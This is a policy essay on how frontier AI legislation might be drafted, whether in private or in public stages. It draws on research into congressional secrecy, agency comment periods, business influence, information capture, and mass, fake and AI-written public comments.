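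Their best example is a pesticide law from 1996. Representative Tom Bliley, a Republican, wanted to repeal a strict rule on carcinogens in processed food, which a court ruling was about to make stricter in practice. Representative Henry Waxman, a Democrat, cared more about raw food, where he thought weak rules put children at risk. They agreed on a single safety standard for both. If Waxman's allies had heard only that he had agreed to repeal the rule on carcinogens, they would probably have revolted. Waxman wrote that the two men trusted each other that, if the talks failed, neither would reveal what the other had been willing to concede. The House passed the law unanimously.

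In the budget talks of 2011 and 2012, by contrast, the elements of a possible deal leaked each time. Democratic activists rejected a less generous inflation adjustment for federal benefits, and Republican activists rejected higher tax rates. SSRC's *Closed-Door Compromise* likewise reports that in 2011 both parties grew wary of their supporters learning what they might concede. One staffer told Lee and a co-author that when news of one provision gets out, people judge it in isolation, and by the time the negotiators can reach the skeptics, "they've already made up their minds."

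A frontier AI bill can easily depend on a trade in which supporters of strict federal duties accept the preemption of state laws, and supporters of preemption accept the duties. If an outline or leak reveals only half of the trade, activists on one side see the part they oppose without the part they would defend.

Other factors may explain why secrecy looks helpful in these cases. The court ruling gave the food industry a strong reason to settle in 1996. The parties to the budget talks disagreed so deeply that the talks might have failed even without a leak. In 2013, a bipartisan group of senators wrote an immigration bill in near secrecy, and it passed the Senate but died in the House. In *The Limits of Legislative Transparency*, Binder replied to critics that she and Lee had claimed that secrecy can improve the odds of a deal, not that openness causes gridlock.

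Private drafting also can't spare legislators the final vote, and those who fear going on record will fear it however the sponsors wrote the bill. In 2012, House Speaker John Boehner asked Republicans to back a bill that would have kept tax cuts for everyone with taxable income under $1 million. The alternative was to let all the cuts expire. The plan failed because too many Republicans refused to go on record for a bill that let anyone's taxes rise.

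### Laws that skipped the committees

Many members of Congress believe that bills do best under "regular order," which the Congressional Research Service's *The "Regular Order"* describes as a process that promotes transparency, deliberation and wide participation. If they are right, bills that party leaders write behind closed doors should pass with less support from the other party. James Curry and Frances Lee tested this in 2018 on 621 important laws enacted between 1987 and 2016. They scored each law on two indexes, one for how far Congress had used the traditional committee process to develop the bill and one for how open the floor debate had been. They also looked at whether the final vote divided the parties.

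Laws that went through committee were about as likely to win bipartisan support as laws that leaders had written in private. Closed floor procedures were associated with more partisan votes, but even among the laws with the most unorthodox floor procedures, only 56% passed on a party vote in the House and 52% in the Senate.

This is good evidence against the view that open committee work builds consensus. It is weaker evidence for private drafting, because every bill in the sample became law. Suppose 30 of every 100 privately written bills passed and only 10 of every 100 openly written ones did. The two groups of laws could still have identical voting patterns, so the study would not show this difference in passage rates, or one in the other direction. Leaders may also save closed procedures for the hardest subjects, in which case equal results would favor secrecy. The index also records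 whether Congress used its committees, not whether the public could read a draft. A discussion draft that never goes to committee would score as unorthodox even if its sponsors had published it a year before the vote.

In Curry and Lee's interviews, veteran members and staff said that private talks avoid obstruction, leaks and lobbying pressure, which the vote counts cannot show. One said that in an open committee session "the bill gets weighed down in partisan attacks and nothing happens." These interviewees know the process well, but they also run the closed negotiations and so may be inclined to defend them.

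### Leaks, resentment and a shortage of friends

The most practical objection to private drafting is that drafts leak, as Anthropic's did in October 2026. A sponsor who publishes a draft can choose the day and explain the trade-offs, whereas a leak leaves the timing, and perhaps the choice of excerpt, to the leaker. According to Binder and Lee, former Representative Barney Frank said that serious negotiations rarely start until very late because early ones risk leaks. Starting late protects the deal but leaves little time to find mistakes. Showing the draft to fewer people also reduces the risk, but then fewer people check it.

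The Philadelphia convention is also a warning. In its last week George Mason proposed a bill of rights, and the delegates, tired and nearly finished, voted it down. Its absence became the opponents' strongest argument against ratification, and supporters had to promise amendments to win several states. The secrecy also caused resentment. Thomas Jefferson, then in Paris, called it an "abominable" precedent. The Constitution still passed, so rules drafted in private can survive both a serious omission and resentment of the secrecy, at least when the drafters are willing to correct the omission afterwards.

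Lee doubts that openness earns Congress much goodwill. She points out that the public thinks less of Congress now than it did in the 1970s, with only about one American in five approving of it in 2019. But much else changed over those decades, and disliking Congress in general is different from objecting to a particular secret. Such an objection can lead to a lawsuit, as it did with the White House's unpublished framework for frontier models. Frontier AI rules may be especially vulnerable to objections about secrecy, since many people already suspect that AI companies write them.

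A bill that nobody has seen also has no defenders. Green-Lowe found that congressional staff constantly asked what other groups thought of a proposal, because most offices want to back bills that can pass. His group was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a modest $5 million measure to stop terrorists from ordering dangerous DNA, and he thought the lack of other names signaled to Congress that experts did not consider the risk important. Waxman dealt with this problem by lining up endorsements first, so that news of the pesticide deal arrived together with the support of farmers, food processors, environmentalists and consumer groups. This approach requires an issue where a few organizations can speak for most of the people affected. It also requires showing those organizations the terms, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

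## The case for publishing in stages

Some drafters think the order of the steps matters more than how open each one is. They would put questions to the public before anyone had written a clause. A few negotiators would then settle the core bargain in private and publish the full text while they still had time to change it.

Publishing in stages lets drafters reach the right readers at each step. Many people outside government know a little about how developers test models or guard their weights, and an official can ask them without revealing what she would concede. A trade of federal duties for preemption is more delicate, so negotiators keep it private until they can announce both parts of the deal. Readers can find faults of wording, such as the gap Bullock found in the whistleblower clause of the Great American AI Act, only in a full text.

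The weak point is the bargain negotiated between the opening questions and the public comments. Commenters who first see it after the negotiators have agreed can correct the clauses around it but will struggle to reopen it, so the opening questions have to cover the subjects to be negotiated. Sant’Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies need outside information most, and are most open to alternatives, well before they publish a proposed rule.

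### Who bothers to comment

A draft also affects which people respond to it. The political scientist Brian Libgober modeled this in *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020). *Formalizing the Theory*, a dissertation appendix, sets out the core of an earlier version. A regulator has its own view of the best policy but also cares, to differing degrees, about what various groups want. Each group knows its own ideal policy, and the regulator has to guess it. If the final rule is x and a group's ideal is p, the group's loss is (x − p)², so a rule twice as far from the ideal hurts four times as much. The process then runs in three steps:

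1. The regulator publishes a proposal.
2. Each group decides whether to pay the cost of commenting, which would tell the regulator the group's ideal. It comments only if it expects the resulting rule to be better for it, by more than that cost, than the rule the regulator would adopt on a guess.
3. The regulator chooses the final rule that best balances its own view against what it now believes the groups want.

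A group that already likes the draft has little to gain from commenting and stays silent. Most comments therefore come from groups that dislike the draft, and when the regulator responds, the rule moves toward their position.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0 means no duties for AI developers and 10 means the strictest duties anyone has proposed. An agency has no view of its own and cares equally about the AI industry and a safety group, so it wants the midpoint between their ideals. It knows from the safety group's publications that the group wants 8, guesses that the industry wants 4, and proposes 6. The industry actually wants 2. Its loss is the square of the distance between the rule and its ideal, so if it keeps quiet, it loses (6 − 2)² = 16. If it comments, the agency will move to 5, the midpoint of 8 and 2, and the loss will fall to 9. The industry comments because the money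 this costs is equivalent to a loss of only 3. The safety group doesn't spend money on a comment because the agency already knows what it wants.

The agency gave both sides equal weight throughout and revised the rule to correct a bad guess. But only the industry commented, and the rule then moved in its favor, so the change would look like capture to anyone comparing the two texts.

Suppose another agency cares three times as much about the industry as about the safety group. It knows from private meetings that the industry wants 2, and it wrongly guesses that the safety group wants 6. Its proposal is three-quarters of 2 plus one-quarter of 6, which is 3. After the safety group comments, the agency moves to 3.5.

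| | Agency that weighs both sides equally | Agency that favors the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | 6 | 3 |
| Who comments | Industry | Safety group |
| Final rule | 5 | 3.5 |
| Direction of change | Toward the industry | Toward the safety group |

The agency that favors the industry ends with the laxer rule, even though its changes after the comment period appear to favor the safety group. The direction of change is therefore weak evidence of whom an agency favors unless one also knows how the agency chose its draft.

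The example assumes that commenters tell the truth. If the industry could convince the even-handed agency that it wanted 0, the final rule would be 4, which the industry would prefer to 5. *Formalizing the Theory* notes that agencies often receive comments and change nothing. This can't happen in the model, because a group that knew it would fail wouldn't go to the trouble of commenting. The appendix suggests that groups may misjudge how much an agency cares about them, or may hope to change that by getting members of Congress involved. They may also comment to please their own members or to keep the right to sue. Still, Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, found that the vast majority of comments inform the regulator and very few threaten it, which fits the model's premise. The model probably suits agencies better than legislatures, since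 the sponsor of a bill needs votes as well as information.

### Drafting strictly in order to concede

A strict draft can bring out information that a moderate one would not. Suppose the industry in the example had wanted 3.5. If the draft were 6, a comment would move the rule only to 5.75 and reduce the industry's loss by about 1.2. That is less than the cost of commenting, which is 3, so the industry would not comment. It would comment on a draft of 8 if it believed the agency would keep 8 when nobody objected.

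The more familiar motive for padding a draft is bargaining. A sponsor who wants a strictness of 6 may expect undecided legislators to demand a cut of two points, whatever the starting point, to show they won something. Drafting at 6 would leave her with 4, so she drafts at 8 to end with 6. Suppose the honest draft has a 55% chance of passing and the padded one, which alarms more companies, has 40%. Multiplying the final strictness by the chance of passing gives 2.2 for the honest draft and 2.4 for the padded one. By this measure, padding is worse than drafting honestly if the padded draft's chance of passing is below about 37%.

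The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* cites a 2007 suggestion by Stuart Shapiro that agencies may "over-propose" to look responsive when the public objects. Agencies may also seek out and grant requests that leave the core of a rule unchanged. Either practice could explain the share of comments that agencies accept on prominent rules, but outsiders have trouble testing these explanations because officials rarely record the rule they privately wanted.

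Padding has drawbacks that the arithmetic leaves out. Readers can't tell whether an excessive clause is a mistake or a bargaining chip, and a sponsor who plans to trade it away won't fix it when someone points it out. Opponents who suspect padding will also ask for more than two points. When Representative Trahan called the Great American AI Act an "opening bid," she was inviting changes, but the phrase also encourages readers to assume that some of the draft is there to be given away.

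### Using procedure as a shield

Publishing a rule in stages improves it only if the people running the process want to learn from it. Rachel Augustine Potter worked in the White House office that reviews agency rules, where she noticed how carefully agency officials chose when to send her material and how to frame it. Her book *Bending the Rules* argues that agencies handle their outside critics in much the same way. She described the research in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019).

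Potter studied federal rulemaking from 1995 to 2014, when its procedures changed little. She measured the accessibility of proposed rules by their word count and readability. When interest groups were watching an agency closely and courts seemed likely to hear a challenge, the agency wrote longer proposals that were harder to read, so critics needed more time and expertise to oppose them. Agencies also consulted more when they expected feedback to strengthen their case and less when they expected it to hurt. They held proposals back until the political climate in Congress or the White House improved.

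Some of this may be innocent, since contested rules are often complicated and take more words to write. Potter therefore studied one case closely, the Food and Drug Administration's rule requiring calorie counts on restaurant menus. Agency officials strongly believed the labels would help reduce obesity, and they faced determined opposition, including from what Potter calls the pizza lobby. She traced their procedural choices and the rule's changing text over the roughly six years before it took effect, and concluded that the procedures did change the policy. This is only one case, though, and the officials already knew what they wanted.

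In her dissertation, *Writing the Rules of the Game*, Potter had similarly argued that agencies become entrenched in what they propose early and then use outreach and timing to protect it. This helps a rule's content survive but makes its flaws harder to correct, because the critics an agency avoids may include the people who know how the rule will fail. Potter is not very worried about this because agency officials are experts and tend to be more moderate than members of Congress. Layne (2025), in *How Long Is Long Enough?*, is more concerned that agencies' freedom over procedure lets them adopt processes that don't meaningfully engage the public.

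Courts can review an agency's comment period, but a bill's sponsors can legally allow only two weeks for comments on hundreds of pages. The public therefore has to rely on the sponsors' good faith. Sponsors could make their good faith easier to judge by announcing in advance the dates of each stage and the terms they regard as settled.

### Asking before drafting

An advance notice is the most formal way for an agency to ask for input before it drafts a rule. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) describes three studies of the practice together, the first by Naughton and colleagues in 2009. They covered 36 Department of Transportation rules that all began with an advance notice, and a sample of almost 500 comments. Early commenters appeared to influence the content of the proposed rules and to stop some rules they did not want.

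Asking early does seem to affect the outcome, but it also gives opponents an early chance to weaken the rules. If developers persuade a drafter at the question stage to leave out a power to shut down models, every later draft will lack it, and comparing the first draft with the final text won't reveal the omission. A staged process can therefore score well on content survival because its largest concession came before the first draft.

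Yackee calls the evidence suggestive. The rules all came from one department, and agencies may well issue advance notices mainly when they are undecided, which would make commenters look more persuasive than they would elsewhere. Advance notices also don't end private lobbying. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, used a survey of early participants to study off-the-record conversations with regulators, and found that these also seemed to shape proposals and keep subjects off the agenda.

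The private conversations may help companies more than the public comments do. In *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (2020), Libgober tracked stock prices in the minutes and hours after the Federal Reserve announced rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. Firms that had met with the Fed before a proposal did better than their closest competitors that had not. Firms that commented later did about as well as close competitors that stayed silent. Libgober is cautious about claiming that the meetings caused the gains. His explanation is that officials have the most freedom to choose before a proposal appears, and meetings reach the officials who have that freedom. If he is right, a company that takes part in the private stage of a frontier AI bill gains an advantage that a generous comment period afterwards may not offset.

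One remedy is to make the early contacts public, as Murphy (2012) recommends in *Enhancing the Role of Public Interest Organizations in Rulemaking via Pre-Notice Transparency*. His proposal would let negotiators keep meeting whomever they like, but outsiders would know whose views the draft might reflect and could respond to those views.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2018 that agencies plan public engagement early. It suggested requests for information, advance notices and outreach to people who seldom comment. A draft report that ACUS (2011) commissioned had considered a tool for later in the process, a "reply comment" period in which people respond to one another's comments. This could be useful for AI rules. If a developer claims that a testing duty is technically impossible, a rival or an academic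 could dispute this before the agency decides.

The most direct precedent in AI is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. NIST asked for information in July 2021 and published a concept paper that December. It released a first draft in March 2022, a second in August, and the final version in January 2023. The second draft changed the substance as well as the wording, replacing the first draft's three classes of qualities of trustworthy AI with a single list. NIST also published successive drafts of its guidance on the misuse of powerful models, one in July 2024 and another in January 2025.

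NIST's record shows that an agency can rework an AI document in public without losing control of it. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that disliked a paragraph could ignore it after publication and had little reason to spend heavily on fighting the drafts. A licensing rule that went through the same steps would face much stronger opposition.

### Months and money

NIST's framework took about eighteen months from the first request to the final text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the second draft and two months before the final version. NIST did not publish its companion guidance on generative AI until July 2024. A binding rule with a fixed computing threshold or a named list of dangerous capabilities would become outdated faster than NIST's general advice. Drafters can reduce this problem by putting the principles in the statute and leaving the thresholds to an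 agency, but the agency then has to go through its own stages.

Delay also suits some participants. Libgober found that many firms commenting on Dodd-Frank rules asked for more time, either to comply or to comment, and he had the impression that some were stalling. Postponing a rule lets a company keep a profitable practice for longer, and a friendlier Congress may be elected in the meantime. In one case, the law gave financial regulators nine months to propose a rule on executive pay. They proposed it just before the deadline and later withdrew it. A bill has less time than a rule, because it has to start again if it has not passed when the two-year Congress ends.

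Firm dates help to some extent. According to Yackee, agencies are more likely to finish a rule when the statute sets a deadline, and they move from proposal to final version more quickly. She also cites her own research against the common view that procedure has made rulemaking unworkably slow. Goodwin (2026), in *A People-centered, Power-conscious Regulatory Democracy Balancing Distributive Justice and Delivery Efficacy*, argues that deliberate engagement with affected people produces better rules and does so faster. That is plausible where early talks prevent a lawsuit or a rewrite, but less so where opponents want no rule at all, because each stage gives them another chance to ask for an extension.

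The other drawback of publishing in stages is that it burdens small organizations more than large ones. Rossi and Stack (2023) write in *Representative Rulemaking* that the organizations an agency regulates often dominate the substantive part of rulemaking. More stages could increase that dominance. If a proper response to each round takes a lawyer and an engineer two weeks each, five rounds would take twenty person-weeks. That is little for a large developer, but about a twelfth of a five-person nonprofit's working time for the year. Yackee's study of rulemaking in one state similarly found that the groups that seemed most successful were those with the resources both to file formal comments and to talk privately with officials.

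Small groups can share the work by forming coalitions. Maraam Dwidar, who also appeared in the Niskanen Center interview, examined about 350 proposed rules and found that coalitions of different kinds of organization had more influence on the final text, but coalitions with greater resources did not. A coalition needs notice of a round and time to agree on what to say, however. Sponsors who want to hear from more than the largest developers would do better to hold two rounds with long notice than five in quick succession.

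## What comment periods change, and for whom

*Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) cites a Government Accountability Office survey in which 49 of 52 agency offices believed that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. Officials have some reason to defend a process they run, but researchers who compare proposals with final rules mostly agree that comments change something, though they disagree about how much changes and who gains. People who prefer private drafting fear comment-period capture, in which one organized interest dominates through expertise, volume or both, and the final text shifts in its favor.

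Almost all the evidence concerns federal agencies, since bills leave researchers much less of a record to work with.

### Does business get its way?

In 1998 Marissa Golden published case studies of eleven rules from several agencies, comparing what commenters asked for with what the agencies changed. Citizens took no part in five of the eight environmental and highway-safety rules, so business often faced little competition from other commenters, but Golden found no consistent pattern of agencies favoring business. No group won much, since agencies changed the core policy of only one rule. Eleven rules are too few to settle the matter, and a different sample might have shown the opposite.

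Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as business's share of the comments rose. They studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, recording whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule moved that way. The main weakness is that the result may not hold for rules that many people are watching. Wagner and colleagues say the rules in the study attracted little public attention, and report that public interest groups filed only 6% of the comments.

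Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) used text analysis to study comments that organizations had signed jointly, on rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. It found that varied coalitions had more influence, but that agencies did not favor coalitions that were dominated by business or merely bipartisan. The published version also found an advantage for larger and better-resourced coalitions, contrary to what she had said about resources in her earlier interview. However, a varied coalition has to find requests that all its members can sign. If those requests tend to be modest, agencies may be granting them for that reason, and the coalition's breadth may matter less than it seems.

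The most recent study again found an advantage for business. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, examined 6,621 letters on 25 corporate governance rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) completed between 2007 and 2023. They identified 49 material changes between the proposed and final rules, and classified 28 as favoring company managers, 13 as favoring shareholders and 8 as favoring neither. They also checked which letters the SEC cited when it explained each change.

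One of the proposals would have made executives wait 120 days before trading shares under a new trading plan. Chevron, FedEx and other companies objected that this was too long, and the SEC shortened the wait to as little as 90 days. The researchers counted the change as a win for those companies' letters and a loss for letters from the AFL-CIO and others that had wanted a long wait. Each letter's net score was its wins minus its losses. After adjusting for length and sophistication, the researchers found that public companies' letters scored 0.35 higher on average than academics' letters, and that the SEC cited them about 69% more often. Du and colleagues suspect that the SEC gives more weight to organizations that can afford to sue.

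The scoring may exaggerate the companies' advantage. About 96% of their letters favored managers, as did 28 of the 41 changes that took a side. If the SEC had picked letters to cite at random when it explained those 41 changes, each citation would have added an average of (28 − 13)/41, or about 0.37, to the score of a letter favoring managers and subtracted the same amount from the score of a letter favoring shareholders. Companies would have looked influential without persuading anybody. The simple count of citations doesn't have this problem, but the SEC also cites letters to disagree with them. Du and colleagues don't claim that the letters caused the changes, since the same companies may have been meeting officials privately.

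Their most surprising result is that when the SEC cited a company's letter in explaining a change that favored managers, the company's shares fell by about 0.7% relative to the market in the three days around the final rule. Shares in the other companies that had written in favor of management rose by about the same amount. Investors apparently thought that the cited companies had won something for their executives at the shareholders' expense. A company's comment gives the view of the people who run it, and its owners or employees may want something else. The same caution would apply to an AI developer's comment on whistleblower protection.

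### The same procedure at three agencies

Wagner and colleagues show how much depends on the agency. They studied 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009, drawn from one program at each of three agencies. The EPA rules required manufacturers to test chemicals for toxicity, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules set workplace standards, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules regulated broadcasting. Law students read each agency's published answers to significant comments and recorded whether the agency had accepted each request and whether the request would have made the rule stricter or looser.

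| | EPA chemical testing | OSHA workplace standards | FCC broadcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules studied | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Industry's share of comments | 89% | 66% | 67% |
| Average number of issues raised per rule | 13 | 45 | 8 |
| Direction of the changes, where coders could tell | 91% looser | 51% stricter, 42% looser | About two looser for each one stricter |

The EPA rejected unopposed suggestions about twice as often as it accepted them. But nearly all of these suggestions came from industry, so nearly every one the EPA accepted loosened a rule. Public interest groups took no part in 31 of the 38 rules. When only one side comments, an agency can reject most suggestions and still shift its rules in that side's favor.

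Wagner and colleagues offer two explanations for the high rejection rate. EPA staff may have found most of the requests scientifically weak, or they may have conceded so much to the companies before publishing the proposal that they saw no reason to concede more. The records can't show which explanation is right.

OSHA also heard mostly from industry, but its rules came out slightly stricter on balance. Labor unions commented on 87% of them, and academics were unusually active. OSHA holds live hearings where the parties can question each other's witnesses. In three rules the researchers studied closely, OSHA accepted comments from nonprofits and academics five to ten times as often as it rejected them, while it accepted and rejected industry comments about equally often.

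OSHA was also more receptive to comments on some subjects than on others. It accepted nearly two comments for every one it rejected on safety standards, which deal with equipment and working practices, but rejected most comments on health standards, which depend on the science of toxic substances. Its proposed safety rule on concrete construction, for example, would have let builders attach loads such as scaffolding to a half-finished structure if the project's engineer or architect approved. Expert witnesses testified that neither was likely to take structural loads into account, so OSHA instead required approval from a "person qualified in structural design." On health standards, by contrast, OSHA refused outright when industry asked it to disregard benign tumors in animal studies of cancer risk.

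At the FCC, businesses often opposed each other. In one rule, the FCC chose a model for predicting television signal strength, which would decide which households could receive certain satellite services. Satellite companies and ordinary broadcasters therefore wanted different assumptions about how much trees and buildings weaken a signal. The FCC cut its values to a third of what it had proposed, which pleased the broadcasters. Groups without much money sometimes won too. Advocates of low-power community radio prevailed more often than not over the National Association of Broadcasters and National Public Radio.

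Participation by rival groups did not guarantee a sensible rule. When the FCC tried to satisfy everybody with its rule on the ownership of television reruns, a federal appeals court overturned it. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the rule gave the impression of "unprincipled compromises of Rube Goldberg complexity."

The main weakness of this research is that it relies on the agencies' own accounts. An agency decides which comments to call significant, and one that wanted to look responsive could dwell on the requests it had granted. The EPA rules are also old, all issued between 1984 and 1993.

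### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how much attention the rules received. A public interest group with few lawyers will have them work on rules its members have heard of, which leaves the obscure ones to business. In a separate study of forty rules and 1,444 comments, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Dwidar likewise found that coalitions did best on rules that drew little attention. Obscurity therefore seems to help those who do comment, usually industry when the rule is technical.

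The effect of comments also depends on the agency. Comments appear to have weakened the EPA's testing rules but slightly strengthened regulation at OSHA. Golden's eleven rules and the Yackees' sample came from different mixtures of agencies, so there was little reason to expect their results to agree.

Researchers also mean different things by influence. One method is to count how many of a commenter's requests the agency met. This captures results, but it gives a later compliance date the same weight as the removal of a whole duty. Another method is to use software to find language in the final rule that resembles the comment. This can cover thousands of documents, but it misses deletions. If a developer persuaded an agency to strike out an audit requirement, the final rule would contain none of the developer's words. The method can also overstate influence, because the overlap would be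 large if the agency quoted the developer's argument at length and then rejected it. Du and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier study by Marianne Bertrand and co-authors, which compared companies' comments with the agencies' discussion of their final rules. Such similarity shows that officials noticed an argument, but they may have rejected it.

None of these methods shows what the agency would have done if nobody had commented. Libgober's warning against inferring favoritism from the direction of a change therefore applies to all of them.

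The studies reasonably support the conclusion that comments change rules, mostly in their details, and that business gains most where it comments almost alone. They don't support the claim that business controls every rule an agency publishes for comment. OSHA heard from industry twice as often as from everyone else and still tightened more provisions than it loosened.

### Information capture

Business sometimes comments alone because nobody else can keep up. In 2010 Wendy Wagner, who also led the study of the three agencies, gave the name "information capture" to a way of controlling a rule by burying it in material. No bribery or threat is necessary. It can happen in four steps:

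1. The law lets anyone file as much as they like, and a company can afford to file a great deal.
2. The agency has to consider all of it and answer the significant points, so its proposals and explanations grow longer and more technical.
3. Groups without scientists and lawyers can no longer follow the argument and drop out.
4. Officials spend their time on the points that remain, nearly all of which come from one side.

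Each document may be accurate and relevant, but together they do damage because a small nonprofit, unlike a large company, lacks the resources to read them all.

Some figures fit this account. In an earlier study of EPA rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner and her co-authors found that industry filed an average of 35 comments per rule, while public interest groups averaged 2.4 and commented on fewer than half of the rules. Two commenters raised 71 separate issues about one of the chemical testing rules. Thomas McGarity has called such filings "blunderbuss" comments because they attack every conceivable part of a proposal.

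Long comments are not always a tactic. OSHA's asbestos hearing produced about 55,000 pages of material, but asbestos is a hard subject, and employers, unions and doctors all had a lot to say about it. Agencies also resist volume better than the theory of information capture might suggest. Wagner and colleagues found no sign that the number of comments or the threat of a lawsuit made any of the three agencies give in. Information capture probably works mainly by driving people away. The EPA could refuse most of what the chemical companies asked for, but it couldn't weigh objections that environmental groups never raised because they had stopped reading.

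A large volume of comments can also defeat a rule, even if none of them persuade the agency. OSHA's openness produced such enormous records that Wagner and colleagues think it may be an agency that "deliberates so thoroughly that it accomplishes very little."

The FCC lets commenters answer each other, which may discourage some padding, because a company that files a weak technical objection can expect a rival to expose it. Its rules attracted the fewest issues of the three programs. But the FCC also tends to split a subject into several smaller rules and settle them one at a time, which would lower the number of issues per rule even if nobody changed how they commented.

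### Mass campaigns and fake comments

Comments can also arrive as mass mailings of short, nearly identical letters. Judge-Lord (2021), in *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?*, used the kind of text matching that detects plagiarism to trace millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 to the groups behind them. One hundred organizations had mobilized more than 80% of the comments. Most were public interest groups working in the same few coalitions. Astroturf campaigns, in which a business pays to create the look of popular support, were rare and arose almost entirely in response to a large public interest campaign. Mass mailings therefore usually come from the side with less money, although only a few organizations have the staff and mailing lists to produce them.

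Form letters don't seem to move agencies much by themselves. Steven Balla and colleagues (2020) studied 1,049 letter campaigns aimed at 22 EPA rules. The EPA was more likely to refer to detailed comments from organizations than to form letters, and the changes it made were closer to what the detailed comments requested. At the SEC, Du and colleagues set aside more than 400,000 form letters, nearly all in favor of shareholders. The SEC cited 13% of the form letters, 23% of original letters overall, and under 7% of original letters from individuals. These percentages appear to count each template once, however many people sent it.

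Judge-Lord thinks researchers should ask whether mass campaigns help the detailed comments they accompany, rather than compare the two. The Sierra Club's lawyers, for example, may write a long technical comment while its online staff collect signatures for a short one, and both serve the same campaign. In *Policy Influence*, a chapter of his dissertation, he grouped comments into 256 coalitions, 46 of which had run mass campaigns. His assistants scored how far each coalition got what it wanted, from −2 to 2. He found little evidence that campaigns directly improved a coalition's chances.

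In the raw averages, organizations' comments scored about zero overall but did worse, at −0.75, when a mass campaign backed them. Groups may call on the public when they already expect to lose, so this gap doesn't show that campaigns backfire. The sample also leans toward contentious rules, because a random sample would have contained almost no campaigns.

Agencies have a legal reason to discount the number of comments. After several campaigns, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained that a rough count of letters for and against a rule might show how interested the public was, but that the bureau had to decide on the facts and the law. Elected officials don't have that constraint, and Judge-Lord found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups had mobilized the public. Coalitions backed by more members were also more successful. But public interest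 groups ran most of the campaigns, while members sided disproportionately with business coalitions, so a group that draws Congress in may mostly help its opponents.

People can easily fake large numbers of comments, as they did in 2017 when the FCC proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Public interest groups may organize most genuine campaigns, but the fake comments came from both sides. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to them. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7 million under invented names.

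Judge-Lord asks why anyone would fake comments that have no effect. One possible reason is that mass comments can, as Rachel Potter has suggested, give an agency's leaders cover for a decision that faces political opposition. A company whose preferred policy is unpopular might pay for that cover, even if nobody at the agency reads the comments. Fake comments also make genuine ones easier to dismiss.

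### Comments that AI writes and reads

Text matching reveals a campaign only when people send nearly the same words. Language models can write a different letter for every name on a list, which makes one campaign look like thousands of people who agree independently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write and submit 1,001 comments on a proposal to change Idaho's Medicaid program, more than half of all the comments the government received. Volunteers who tried to tell the model's comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. Current models write far better than the one he used.

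Still, if agencies pay little attention to how many comments they receive, better-disguised mass comments shouldn't change many rules. Technical comments may be the greater danger. A filing that raises a wide range of objections used to take lawyers and engineers weeks, and a model can now draft one in an afternoon. Small groups can use the same tools, which narrows the gap between them and large companies but gives everyone more to read.

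Polished writing alone may not gain individuals much. Du and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 score each SEC letter from 1 to 10 for sophistication, including its evidence, expertise and clarity. Individuals' letters averaged 3.4, while those from law firms and similar advisers averaged 8.2. Sophisticated letters did better overall, but once the researchers accounted for the type of sender, sophistication made no detectable difference. This could mean that the SEC mainly weighs who is writing.

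The same study shows how AI could help people read comments. GPT-4 classified thousands of letters by the position they took. It also sorted the changes in the rules, and people checked that part of its work. Agencies already hire contractors to organize and summarize comments on large rules, and a model could do much of this more cheaply. It could also help a three-person nonprofit find which of 500 filings oppose the clause it cares about. That would weaken information capture at the point where small groups drop out.

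But sorting letters for and against a rule is easier than noticing that one of them points out a serious mistake in it. The testimony about engineers and scaffolding was a small point in a long proceeding, and a summary that reported "general support with some technical concerns" would have omitted it. An official who relies on summaries needs some way to check what they leave out, such as reading a random sample of the filings in full. Commenters will also learn to write for the software, as website owners learned to write for search engines.

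### What carries over to frontier AI

A comment period on frontier AI rules would share something with each of the three programs. Like the EPA's chemical testing rules, the rules would bind a small number of companies that know more about their products than anyone in government. A former EPA employee told Wagner and colleagues that companies knew far more about the toxicity of their own chemicals than the agency's toxicologists did, because the companies had developed those chemicals. AI developers have a similar advantage with models they have not yet released.

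Frontier AI rules would attract more attention than the EPA's. A bill that regulates frontier AI draws in unions, child safety groups, academics and policy analysts, so the comments look more like OSHA's. But that attention may not last beyond the bill. A proposed rule from CAISI on audit procedures under the Great American AI Act would be long, technical and dull, and most of the groups that fought over preemption would have moved on. Capture seems most likely there, out of all the comment periods that frontier AI legislation could produce.

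Disagreements among developers could help keep their comments accurate. A company that sells access to a closed model and one that publishes its model's weights would probably disagree about security requirements, as satellite companies and broadcasters disagreed about signal strength. Each would have a reason to correct the other's exaggerations. They would have no such reason where their interests coincide, as they might on whether a developer may choose its own auditor. On those questions, only outsiders who have the resources to keep reading the drafts are likely to object.

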